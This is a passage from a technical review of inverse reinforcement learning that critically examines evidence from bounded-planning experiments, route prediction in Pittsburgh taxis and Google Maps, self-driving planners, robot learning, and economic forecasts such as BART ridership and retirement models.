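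In the first test, five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits of different value. The model was given the agents' search method and had to infer both their budgets and the values of the exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and correctly predicted 44% of actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20 steps.

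Jacob and colleagues do not report how close the inferred values of the exits were to the true ones. They suggest that errors in those values account for all the remaining prediction errors, but some of the prediction errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. Still, the test shows that an analyst can recover a planning limit under ideal conditions, but it does not show that doing so leads to the right preferences.

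The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. Speakers adapt to the alternatives, and may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. In the model, a speaker with no budget describes the colour literally, and each additional step in the budget adds reasoning about how the other player would interpret the words.

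The game assigned the speaker a colour, so this is another test of inferring a real person's known goal. When the model used separate budgets for players of different skill, it identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. When it used separate budgets for rounds of different difficulty, it scored 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a purely literal model.

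The inferred budgets made more sense than the Boltzmann noise levels. The model treated the least successful players as entirely literal and more successful ones as a mixture of literal and strategic speakers. When the researchers divided the rounds by difficulty, the model inferred strategic speech only in the hardest ones. So the model may have captured a real difference between players, but this hardly improved its inferences about what they meant.

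For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses more of its budget on promising moves. They assumed that everyone wanted to win. They first trained networks on about 6 million moves from online games to estimate the value of each position and the moves people tend to play. They then used another 50,000 moves to infer the budgets of different groups.

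Direct imitation predicted 42.06% of players' moves, and search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64%. Inferring a separate budget for each skill level raised this to 44.17%. An alternative model, which kept the budget fixed but varied how much players trusted the search over their first instincts, reached 43.77%. Inferring budgets therefore predicted only about 48 more of the 12,040 test moves than this alternative.

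The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time available, from games of under 30 seconds to games of 25 minutes or more. The effect of time is the most persuasive, because the clock limits how long a person can think and the researchers did not have to infer the time limit from the moves. However, players often choose how long their games are, so people who prefer slow games may differ in other ways. The rival model showed a similar but weaker pattern, in which players relied more on search if they were stronger or had longer games.

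In the chess tests, allowing for limited search improved predictions a little. The tests did not show whether the algorithm can recover preferences, because the analyst supplied the preference.

### Planning with a simplified picture of the task

A person can also search thoroughly but with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a cycle lane they haven't noticed. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

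Ordinary Bayesian IRL infers which reward would lead a well-informed planner to take the observed route. Inverse construal infers a reward and a construal together, using a likelihood in which the transition probabilities the person plans with replace the true ones. Banerjee and colleagues' attention-aware method is similar, but it models what drivers notice as depending on how much noticing it would improve their plan.

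Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in grids that contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that walkers could pass through. The four kinds of walker differed in whether they preferred pink or yellow and whether they noticed the notches. Each walked through three grids.

The difficult case was the walker who preferred pink but had not noticed the notches. In one grid, this walker could reach pink without using a notch, and did. In the other two, the only way to pink was through a notch, so the walker went to yellow. Ordinary IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. The two methods did equally well for the walkers who noticed the notches.

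This directly supports the wrong-reward reading, since the same algorithm failed only when its assumption about the walker was wrong. The single grid with an open path to pink was essential because if every path to pink had gone through a notch, the walker would have chosen yellow every time, whichever goal they preferred.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much performance the analyst can lose by assuming that the person sees the task accurately. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and one notch that the person mistakes for a wall, the bound is 180. Under those conditions, the performance of any two policies can differ by at most 20, so the bound doesn't help estimate the loss, and the simulation is better evidence.

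Finally, 100 people watched the same routes and judged each walker's preference. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right, and in the difficult case 70% were. However, they had first read instructions saying that walkers might not notice the notches and always went to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. These are the main assumptions of the joint method, so the experiment shows that people can use them but doesn't test whether they would think of them unprompted.

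### What agreement with human judges shows

Evans and colleagues justify using human judges by arguing that people are experts at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. This is reasonable for a walk to lunch. But Alice was fictional, so she had no true preferences against which to check the judges' answers. Agreement between the algorithm and the judges therefore shows only that the algorithm explains behaviour as people do. If people are too ready to see temptation in an unexpected stop, an algorithm that includes temptation will agree with them and make the same error.

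An algorithm that matches human judges has probably captured some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. The match doesn't show that these assumptions are correct, and adding more judges who share them wouldn't either.

A model's agreement with human judges is more informative when the researchers know the true goal, as with the gem mazes and the notches, because they can check whether the judges were right. Even then, a correlation can hide the errors that matter most. Across the four kinds of walker, the joint method's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Ordinary IRL's had a correlation of 0.76, even though it was confidently wrong in the only difficult case. With only four data points, the 0.76 correlation was not statistically significant.

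People can also infer a goal correctly without being able to explain the behaviour. In Alanqary and colleagues' experiments, 81% of participants in the maze task and 70% in the block task noticed when an agent had made a mistake, but participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Human judgements may therefore be a better standard for what someone wanted than for which limit caused their mistake. Evans and colleagues prioritise finding alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

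### What the analyst has to supply

All of these models start with a good deal of information that an analyst would not normally have about a stranger.

| Model | Supplied in advance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs and temptation | Map, form of discounting, range of possible values and beliefs | Values, beliefs, discounting, noise |
| SIPS | Map, 3 to 20 possible goals, heuristic, typical search budget | Goal and partial plans |
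| Latent budgets in chess | Wish to win, value of positions, search algorithm | Distribution of budgets in each group |
| Inverse construal | Map, two goals, two ways of seeing the notches | Preferred goal and construal |

SIPS infers how far an agent searched on each occasion, but the analyst has to specify how far it usually searches. Moderate errors in this value did little harm in the block task. In the gem task, accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53% when the agents were less persistent than specified, partly because such agents behave more randomly.

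Assuming the wrong heuristic could reduce accuracy more. In the block task, SIPS ranked the true goal first 77% of the time when it assumed the heuristic that the agent used, but only 33% of the time when it assumed that the agent merely counted the unfinished parts of the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether observers need a good model of a person's heuristics to infer their goals.

The algorithm can also infer only the goals on its list. If Alice went into the doughnut shop to meet a friend, but the list includes only food, the algorithm will still divide all of its probability among the restaurants. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook, and that a list of construals written by hand would not be enough.

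## Field use in navigation, driving and robotics

Researchers in the field can only record what people do, because they cannot assign them a goal or pay them by known rules. They then check whether a model predicts the recorded behaviour, or whether a machine that optimises the inferred reward does its job well. The largest studies are about how people choose a route, which suits IRL because a road map already gives the states, the actions and where each action leads.

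### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

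The algorithm described each route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and inferred one set of weights on those totals for all the drivers. It then predicted the most likely route for each test trip, given its start and destination.

The study's figure of nearly 80% is the average share of a trip's distance on which the predicted and actual routes agreed (78.8%), not the share of trips predicted correctly. The prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on only 53.0% of trips. A model that chose the fastest route based on each road's speed scored 72.4% and 43.1% on the same two measures. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore added about 6 percentage points to the average shared distance and 10 to the share of trips that met the 90% threshold.

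### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea to the world's roads. Rawat and Rust call this the largest published real-world use of IRL that they know of. The road graph has 200 million states, and the actions are the turns from one road segment to the next. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and validated on another 10 million. The average drive was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments.

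To make the problem manageable, the researchers divided the world into regions, learned a separate reward for each, and merged any segment with only one exit into the next. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

The reward has two parts. A neural network calculates the first from features of the road, such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The second is an adjustment for each link in the road graph, and these adjustments account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. A penalty on the size of the adjustments discourages those that do little to improve the predictions.

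Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in route quality. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a post for Google, defines this as the relative increase in the share of trips that exactly match the suggested route. The baseline was the fastest predicted route, with hand-tuned penalties for undesirable features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or 16% of the baseline. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

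The 24% figure is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, and matches the results from nine metropolitan test areas. The paper describes the improvement as global, but it had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. The gain also varied by city, from 3% to 43% across the 24 cities on a map in the paper.

The results from the nine test areas show where the improvement came from.

| Route model | Exact matches, driving (%) | Exact matches, two-wheelers (%) |
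|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Maximum entropy, weighted features | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| RHIP, weighted features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Maximum margin, network and link adjustments | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Bayesian IRL, network and link adjustments | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy, network and link adjustments | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP, network and link adjustments | 50.3 | 55.6 |

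Barnes and colleagues developed the RHIP (receding horizon inverse planning) algorithm. With a simple weighted sum of road features as the reward, it gained about 3 percentage points over the baseline for driving. The richer reward added nearly 5 more, mostly because of the link adjustments. Replacing maximum-entropy IRL with RHIP added only 0.2 points. The researchers call RHIP's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. They note that their test is conservative because all the methods predicted the same trips.

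The link adjustments improve predictions partly by correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate, and the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and people regularly drove through, so the algorithm gave the road a large positive adjustment. In Spokane, it gave a large negative adjustment to a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections are useful, but they don't show that drivers like or dislike the roads themselves. The inferred reward includes anything that helps predict the routes, including corrections for errors in the analyst's model of the world.

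The trips also came from people using Google Maps to navigate. A driver who follows the app's suggestion without thinking counts as having chosen that route. The algorithm may therefore have partly learned the earlier system's recommendations. This probably makes the reported gain an underestimate, since drivers following the app's suggestions would raise the baseline's match rate too.

### The ten-step horizon

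RHIP has a setting, H, that controls how much of the route the algorithm treats as uncertain. Each update of the reward works as follows:

1. Using the current reward, the algorithm finds the best route from every road to the destination and records its value.
2. It works backwards from these values for H steps, replacing the value of the best option with the smoothed maximum of maximum-entropy IRL.
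3. It predicts that the driver will choose with Boltzmann noise for H steps, then follow the best route to the destination.
4. It compares the predicted roads with those the driver took, and changes the reward to bring the two closer.

This is maximum-entropy IRL if H is infinite, Bayesian IRL if H is 1, and a maximum-margin method if H is 0.

In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead to a destination. Two begin with a left turn and separate later, and the third begins with a right turn. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts a left turn two thirds of the time. Bayesian IRL compares only the best route after each turn, so it predicts an even split. With H = 10, the fork between the two left-turn routes makes a left turn more likely only if the fork comes within ten steps.

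Barnes and colleagues found that H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that this setting may also describe drivers better, because people may consider all the routes within some distance and only approximate the rest, much as they plan the next hour in detail and the next five years roughly.

The result could also be a product of the computation. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the probabilities of every possible route, including ones that circle the block many times. If each extra step triples the number of possible routes and has a reward of −1, the total weight of all routes with n steps is proportional to (3 × e⁻¹)ⁿ, or about 1.10ⁿ, which grows without limit, so the model driver never reaches the destination. With a reward of −1.2 per step, it is about 0.90ⁿ, which shrinks, and the calculation works. Barnes and colleagues prove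 a general version of this condition and report that training became unstable when rewards came close to zero. A finite H avoids the problem entirely. With an infinite horizon, careful settings kept it under control but may have left the model slightly worse than it could have been.

Both explanations may be partly right, and a difference of 0.2 percentage points isn't enough to tell them apart. Running the two algorithms on simulated trips from a true maximum-entropy driver would help, because any advantage for H = 10 would then have to come from the computation.

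Even if the ten-step model describes drivers better, it doesn't show that they look only ten steps ahead, because every choice in the model still depends on the value of the best route all the way to the destination. The two-step planner outside the café, by contrast, ignored the restaurant completely. Barnes and colleagues cite a 2015 method by MacGlashan and Littman that does ignore rewards beyond the horizon, but they did not include it in their comparison. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether short-sightedness distorts inferred preferences. It does show that a flexible reward mattered much more for predicting routes than the assumption about planning did.

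### Self-driving cars

Engineers find it difficult to specify how hard a car's planner should brake and how much room it should leave. *Driving with Style* (2019) used IRL to learn the weights of a planner's reward from human driving. The planner imposed safety constraints separately, so the learned reward affected only the style of driving.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) took this division further with DriveIRL, a planner built at the self-driving company Motional. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths the car could follow. A safety filter removes any that could lead to a collision if the car ahead brakes hard. A neural network, the only learned part of the planner, then scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The researchers trained the network on about 556 hours of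 expert driving in Las Vegas, without lane changes, because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic.

In simulations of recorded scenes, the car's path differed from the human driver's by about 2.4 metres on average, compared with 4.5 metres for a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. Both figures include a penalty for facing a different direction. The collision rate was 0.3% without the safety filter, 0.1% with it, and 0.5% for the formula. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road.

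Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Las Vegas Strip. The operator took over where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the test rules required every takeover. The test showed that a learned reward could control a car in dense traffic, but fewer than 16 miles of autonomous driving are far too few to measure safety.

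IRL has a smaller role in Motional's later planner, described in Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), *TreeIRL*. A search program looks up to eight seconds ahead and proposes paths using a reward whose weights the engineers set by hand, such as 10 for a collision and 0.1 for departing from the speed limit. The IRL model, trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, then picks the most human-like of these paths. Tomov and colleagues describe the search as responsible for safety and progress, and IRL for comfort. They tested the planner on more than 500 miles of public roads and report that it gave the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving.

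The training is relevant to planning limits because the algorithm gives less weight to differences between the car's path and the human's when they lie further in the future. Tomov and colleagues explain that a driver may later react to something nobody could have foreseen, such as a light turning green. Without this adjustment, the algorithm would treat the reaction as part of the driver's original plan.

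### Helicopters and robot arms

Helicopter aerobatics was an early success for learning from demonstrations. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng recorded an expert pilot flying a remote-controlled helicopter, then used the recordings to build a controller that could perform flips, rolls and loops. None of the pilot's attempts was perfect, but the errors varied, so part of the method compared several attempts to estimate the path he had been trying to fly. The researchers reported in 2010 that their controllers flew as well as the pilot, and often better. If the pilot had repeated the same mistake on every attempt, however, it would have looked intentional. The researchers also knew which manoeuvre he was attempting, so they had to work out how to fly it well, not what he wanted.

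IRL has been harder to apply to robot arms. An IRL algorithm usually has to try out a new policy each time it changes the reward. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods could need thousands of attempts. Adversarial methods are also unstable, because the reward keeps changing while the robot is learning to maximize it.

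Han and colleagues' method, MPAIL2, has the robot learn a model of how its actions affect what its sensors observe, so that it can test plans in the model before it moves. Meanwhile, a reward network learns to score what happened in the human demonstrations above what happened in the robot's own attempts. The robot sees the demonstrations but not the human operator's commands. The researchers compared MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning, which did receive the commands.

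| Task | MPAIL2, best saved version (%) | MPAIL2, last version (%) | Behaviour cloning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100 | 62 | 94 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82 | 68 | 12 |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 34 |

The robot learned to pick up and place the object in under 40 minutes, without earlier training. A standard reinforcement-learning method with access to the human commands and, where available, a hand-written reward never succeeded in the same time. Without the planning step, success at picking and placing fell to 16% at best.

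The success rates of the best versions overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose those versions after measuring how often each saved version succeeded. The last versions are closer to what a user would get, and for the mug they did no better than behaviour cloning. These percentages also measure only task performance.

Han and colleagues also report transfer to new tasks, such as placing the object in the opposite direction. The robot started the new task with everything it had learned from the old one, including its model of the world, and then continued training. Its success rate on the reversed task was 94%, compared with 53% for a robot that started from nothing. This transfer is useful for robotics, but it doesn't test whether the old reward would produce good behaviour in a new environment.

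Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Pixels*) learn a reward from only five demonstrations. A language model writes a short program that estimates task progress from the movements of the objects, and a separate procedure tunes the program's numerical parameters. The robot receives the change in estimated progress as a reward (potential shaping), in addition to a signal for whether the task succeeded. Xu and colleagues report that the same reward worked for new positions, camera angles and objects on a real robot arm.

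The success signal defines the goal, and the demonstrations only help the robot reach it faster, because shaping does not change the best policy. The method avoids the hardest part of IRL, which is inferring what the person wants from demonstrations.

### What engineers use instead

Xu and colleagues say that classical IRL is difficult to deploy on robots because it often needs features chosen in advance, strong assumptions about behaviour or many demonstrations. The alternatives they describe also have drawbacks. Models trained on images and text can score a robot's progress from a written description of the task, but the scores may jump from one moment to the next. Reward models trained on robot recordings are more accurate, but one needed over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding T-shirts. Language models can also write reward functions as code, but the code usually needs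 exact object positions, which are hard to get outside a simulator.

For driving, Tomov and colleagues describe two main learning-based alternatives. Behaviour cloning improves with more data, but ordinary driving contains few near-crashes to learn from. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can include as many crashes as training requires, but engineers have to write the reward and build realistic traffic. The Gigaflow system addresses the traffic problem by using the same policy to control every car, so the traffic improves as the policy learns. Its designers did not have to infer what human drivers want, and according to Tomov and colleagues, it surpassed the previous best results on several driving benchmarks.

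In route planning, inferring a reward has a clear practical advantage over learning a policy. A policy has to specify a turn for every combination of road and destination, so on a graph with 200 million states it needs up to 200 million times as many entries as a policy for one destination. A reward needs only one value for each turn, whatever the destination. Google can calculate these values once, store them, and use a fast search program to find the best route for each request. The same reward also predicts trips to different destinations on the same roads, which is a limited form of transfer. Accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues used a reward from one region to predict routes in another, which they attribute to local preferences.

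### Predicting routes without recovering preferences

Nobody knows the true reward in any of these projects. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even though they tried to remove poor routes from the data.

The inferred reward also depends on which features the engineers provide. None of the 22 features in the taxi study recorded traffic or the time of day. If drivers avoided a main road at rush hour, the inferred reward could only represent this as a dislike of main roads. In one test of DriveIRL, removing the feature that measures time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. The human driving data was the same, but the algorithm had lost its best way of representing the drivers' caution.

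Engineers also correct the demonstrations. DriveIRL learned from the proposed path closest to the human driver's, after excluding paths that would have led to a collision. Without this exclusion, the collision rate rose to 3.6%, so the reward that worked on the road partly reflected the engineers' choices.

Drivers' ignorance of a route is harder to correct for. Suppose a shortcut saves five minutes, but only 20% of drivers know about it, and all of them take it. The other 80% take the main road. An analyst assumes that everyone knows both routes, that σ is 1, and that each minute costs 0.2. Because the main road is four times as popular, the analyst infers that it is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than the shortcut. But the five minutes saved are worth 1 in the shortcut's favour, so the analyst has to add a penalty of 2.39 for using the shortcut, equivalent to about 12 minutes of driving.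 The model would then fit the data perfectly.

A route planner using this reward would send everyone along the main road and match 80% of trips. A planner that recommended the shortcut would match only 20%, although every driver who followed it would arrive sooner. A higher match rate can therefore mean worse advice. This mistake may be less common in Google's data, because people using navigation don't need to know the roads themselves. It is still possible wherever the app has never suggested the better route.

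Barnes reports that the model also produced "intuitive wins" in live experiments, but gives no figures for how much time users saved or whether they preferred the new routes. Such figures would be better evidence of what drivers want than another increase in the match rate. Predicting how drivers respond when a road or a fare changes would be a more demanding test of the inferred preferences, and economists have tried this with models of transport demand.

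## Economic models checked against later behaviour

Economists often estimate preferences to forecast how people will respond to an untried policy. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and has changed it too little for past behaviour to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated Danish drivers' preferences and simulated a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax. Most people were better off in the simulation, but only a real tax change could confirm that. In a few other cases, conditions did change, and researchers could compare the predictions of a model fitted under the old conditions with behaviour under the new ones.

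### One model with two interpretations

Economists use a model called dynamic discrete choice, which adds a hidden, temporary taste ε(a) to the reward of each action. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the tastes are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long upper tail) with mean zero and scale σ, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that the person chooses action a, and the smoothed maximum gives the expected value of the best action.

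Maximum-entropy IRL has no hidden tastes. Instead, the person receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, and chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − σ log π(a | s)]

The solution is the same Boltzmann formula, and the maximum is the same smoothed maximum. The bonus term also has a counterpart in the economic model, where −σ log π(a | s) is the average hidden taste for action a when the person takes it. A driver who takes the back road on 30% of mornings does so when their taste for it is unusually strong, averaging 1.20σ. On the other mornings, their taste for the motorway averages 0.36σ.

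*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the two fields reached this model from different starting points. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that when σ = 1, the same reward and discount factor produce the same distribution of trajectories in both fields' versions of the model, so recorded behaviour cannot distinguish them.

The interpretation still matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. When σ = 1, a car that always takes the motorway makes the driver better off by an average of 0.25 per trip if the back-road mornings are mistakes, but worse off by an average of 0.36 if they reflect passing tastes.

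### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the best-known early test, the economist Daniel McFadden set out in the early 1970s to forecast the use of BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, before it opened. He recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast predicted BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while his team's model, based on surveys of individual travellers, predicted 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The test involved a single choice, how to travel to work, so it did not test planning ahead.

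McFadden adds that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it underestimated how many would reach BART by car or bus. It also predicted too much bus use.

A similar model did much worse. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) estimated preferences from 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, then predicted the choices of a sample surveyed afterwards.

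| Way of getting to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BART, driving to the station | 3.9 | 5.2 |

In total, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, and the actual share was 6.8%. Train considered three possible causes. One was a property of the Boltzmann formula: the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. This property lets an analyst add a new option to the model, but it can give absurd results. If half of commuters drive and half take the bus, the formula predicts that adding a train exactly like the bus would cut the share who drive to a third. Two models without this property still overpredicted public transport, by 35% and 22%,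 compared with 37% for the original, so the property was not the main cause.

A larger problem was that nobody had yet chosen BART, so Train had no data for estimating the effect of its unmeasured qualities. He assumed that they were the same as those of a bus within walking distance. When he refitted the model to the later sample, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than he had assumed.

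The walking times to bus stops were also too short, because they came from a plan for 1980 that included many bus lines not yet running in 1975. This error was in the description of the environment, so it would have distorted the forecast even if the inferred preferences had been perfect.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

A field experiment gives a cleaner test, because a control group shows what would have happened without the change. The analyst fits a model to the control group alone, simulates the new policy, and compares the predicted effect with the observed difference between the treated and control groups. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin's 2006 study of school subsidies in Mexico, in which a model fitted this way accurately predicted how the subsidy changed behaviour. Families in the control group had received no subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin had to infer its effect from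 how those families responded to other costs and benefits.

Rawat and Rust report the same kind of success for the 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. This study is especially relevant because its model was a version of AIRL, with neural networks that processed the text of each chapter. Lee, Sudhir and Wang also used the model to simulate new pricing policies, such as letting readers wait for free access. Rawat and Rust do not say how large the prediction errors were in either study, so their claim that the models predicted "accurately" is hard to compare with the BART results.

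### Three rules for deciding when to retire

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, tested whether a model of full planning predicts better than a simpler rule. They studied 993 male office workers aged 50 or over at a large American company, whose pension plan rewarded staying until 55 and then encouraged people to leave before 65. In 1982, the company unexpectedly offered a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary to most workers over 55 who left that year. The researchers fitted their models to departures in 1980, then used them to predict departures in 1982 among the 800 men who remained.

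The models differ in how a worker evaluates the future:

- The dynamic programming model assumes full planning. Each year, the worker compares retiring now with working one more year and then choosing again with new information.
- The option value model also considers every possible retirement date, but it calculates the average value of each date and compares retiring now with the best of them. It ignores the benefit of being able to change plans later.
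- The probit models are statistical formulas that predict retirement from quantities such as pension wealth and the gain from working one more year. Most of them look no further ahead than that year.

Suppose retiring now is worth 10 and retiring next year is worth 9. Working beyond next year will be worth either 12 or 6, with equal probability, and the worker will learn which before deciding whether to retire next year. Under the option value rule, both later dates are worth 9 on average, so the worker retires now. A full planner expects to take the 12 if possible and the 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5, and so keeps working. Belloni (2008) notes that economists first saw the option value model as a suboptimal solution to the full planning problem. In that sense it describes a bounded agent, though one who looks many years ahead.

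The table shows the percentage of workers of each age who left during the year. The dynamic programming column is for the version with Gumbel tastes, which corresponds to maximum-entropy IRL.

| Age | Actual, 1981 | Actual, 1982 with bonus | Option value prediction for 1982 | Dynamic programming prediction for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
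| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |

Both models correctly predicted a very large response. At the actual 1982 rates, 77% of a group of 50-year-olds would have left by age 60, compared with 37% at the 1981 rates. The option value model predicted 86%, and the dynamic programming model predicted 92%.

Lumsdaine and colleagues give the option value model a slight advantage, but dynamic programming did better on their own chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual departures across all ages. The statistic was 24 to 34 for the dynamic programming versions and 38 to 44 for the option value versions, where lower is better. Dynamic programming's advantage comes from the oldest workers. From ages 55 to 62, the option value model missed the actual departure rate by an average of 7 percentage points and dynamic programming by 11.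 From 63 to 65, the average error was 31 points for the option value model and 16 for dynamic programming.

The probit models did worst, with chi-square statistics from 57 to over 500. One had fitted the 1980 departures better than any of the forward-looking models, but it greatly overpredicted the response to the bonus. Another, which included the worker's age, also fitted 1980 well but predicted almost no response, because it reflected the usual timing of departures but not the reasons for them. Choosing the model that best fitted the 1980 data would therefore have led to a poor forecast.

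These results are evidence against extreme short-sightedness, at least when the decision is this important and the rules are this explicit. They give little reason to prefer full planning to the simpler rule. Lumsdaine and colleagues point out that the comparison between those two is also imperfect, because the option value model allows a worker's unobserved tastes to persist from year to year and most versions of the dynamic programming model do not.

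People may also reach similar decisions without either calculation. In a comment published with the study, the benefits consultant Sylvester Schieber suggested that workers notice which of their retired colleagues live comfortably, and leave when their own circumstances match. He also objected that the data show who left the company, not who retired, and that some workers may have taken the bonus and found another job. In that case, the taste for retirement estimated by the models would partly reflect the prospect of a second salary.

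### Similar forecasts from different preferences

The retirement models made broadly similar forecasts for 1982 but implied very different preferences. The last column of the table shows a second prediction, for a reform that would delay Social Security (state pension) payments from age 62 to 65. The figures are for one version of each model.

| Model | Mismatch with 1982 departures (chi-square) | Earned dollars equal to one dollar in retirement | Yearly discount factor | Predicted fall in departures at 62 after the reform (percentage points) |
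|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | 37.5 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Dynamic programming, Gumbel tastes | 33.5 | 1.88 | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| Dynamic programming, normal tastes | 25.0 | 2.98 | 0.92 | 3.6 |

A dollar ten years away is worth less than one cent today with a discount factor of 0.62, and about 42 cents with 0.92. An analyst who had tried only the Gumbel version might have concluded that these workers hardly cared about the future. Yet both dynamic programming models assume full planning and differ only in the assumed distribution of the hidden tastes. Their predictions of the reform's effect also differ by a factor of more than two, and the response to the bonus could not have revealed this difference.

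Leaving out part of the environment had an even larger effect. When Lumsdaine and colleagues fitted the normal version without the company pension, it predicted that the same reform would reduce departures at 62 by 21 points instead of 3.6.

A correct forecast can leave the reward ambiguous even when the behavioural model is exactly right. A bonus, subsidy or toll adds a known amount to the reward of some actions and does not change where actions lead. Adding the same payment to two rewards that differ only by potential shaping leaves that difference unchanged, so both predict the same response. The driver, for example, turns left towards the bridge on 73% of mornings. If a left turn now incurs a toll equivalent to ten minutes, the true reward and the log-policy reward both predict 50% left turns. Their predictions differ only when the roads change, as with the diversion.

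Successful forecasts of how people respond to a subsidy or a retirement bonus therefore support using the model for other payments of a similar kind and size, provided the analyst has correctly estimated how much people care about money. They are much weaker evidence that the model would predict the response to a new road or railway. Google's route model is accurate on existing roads but has yet to pass a published test of predicting the response to new ones.

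### Inferring beliefs when the payoff is known

Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could fix the reward and infer the server's beliefs. According to Rawat and Rust, the states in Anderson and colleagues' model are the possible scores within a game, the actions are the directions of the serve, and the unknowns are the server's beliefs about how each direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

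Suppose a server wins 65% of points when serving to the right and 60% when serving to the left, but usually serves left. An IRL algorithm that assumed accurate beliefs would infer that the server enjoys serving left. If winning is all that matters, the server must instead overestimate how well the left serve works. The choices fit both explanations, and the study rules out the first by assuming that the server cares only about winning. It also has to restrict the form the beliefs can take, because behaviour at each score provides too few numbers to estimate them without restrictions.

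Even with the reward fixed, a false belief is only one possible explanation. A player might know how often each serve succeeds and still be unable to work out the best mixture of serves during a match. Rawat and Rust say relatively little work has distinguished an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

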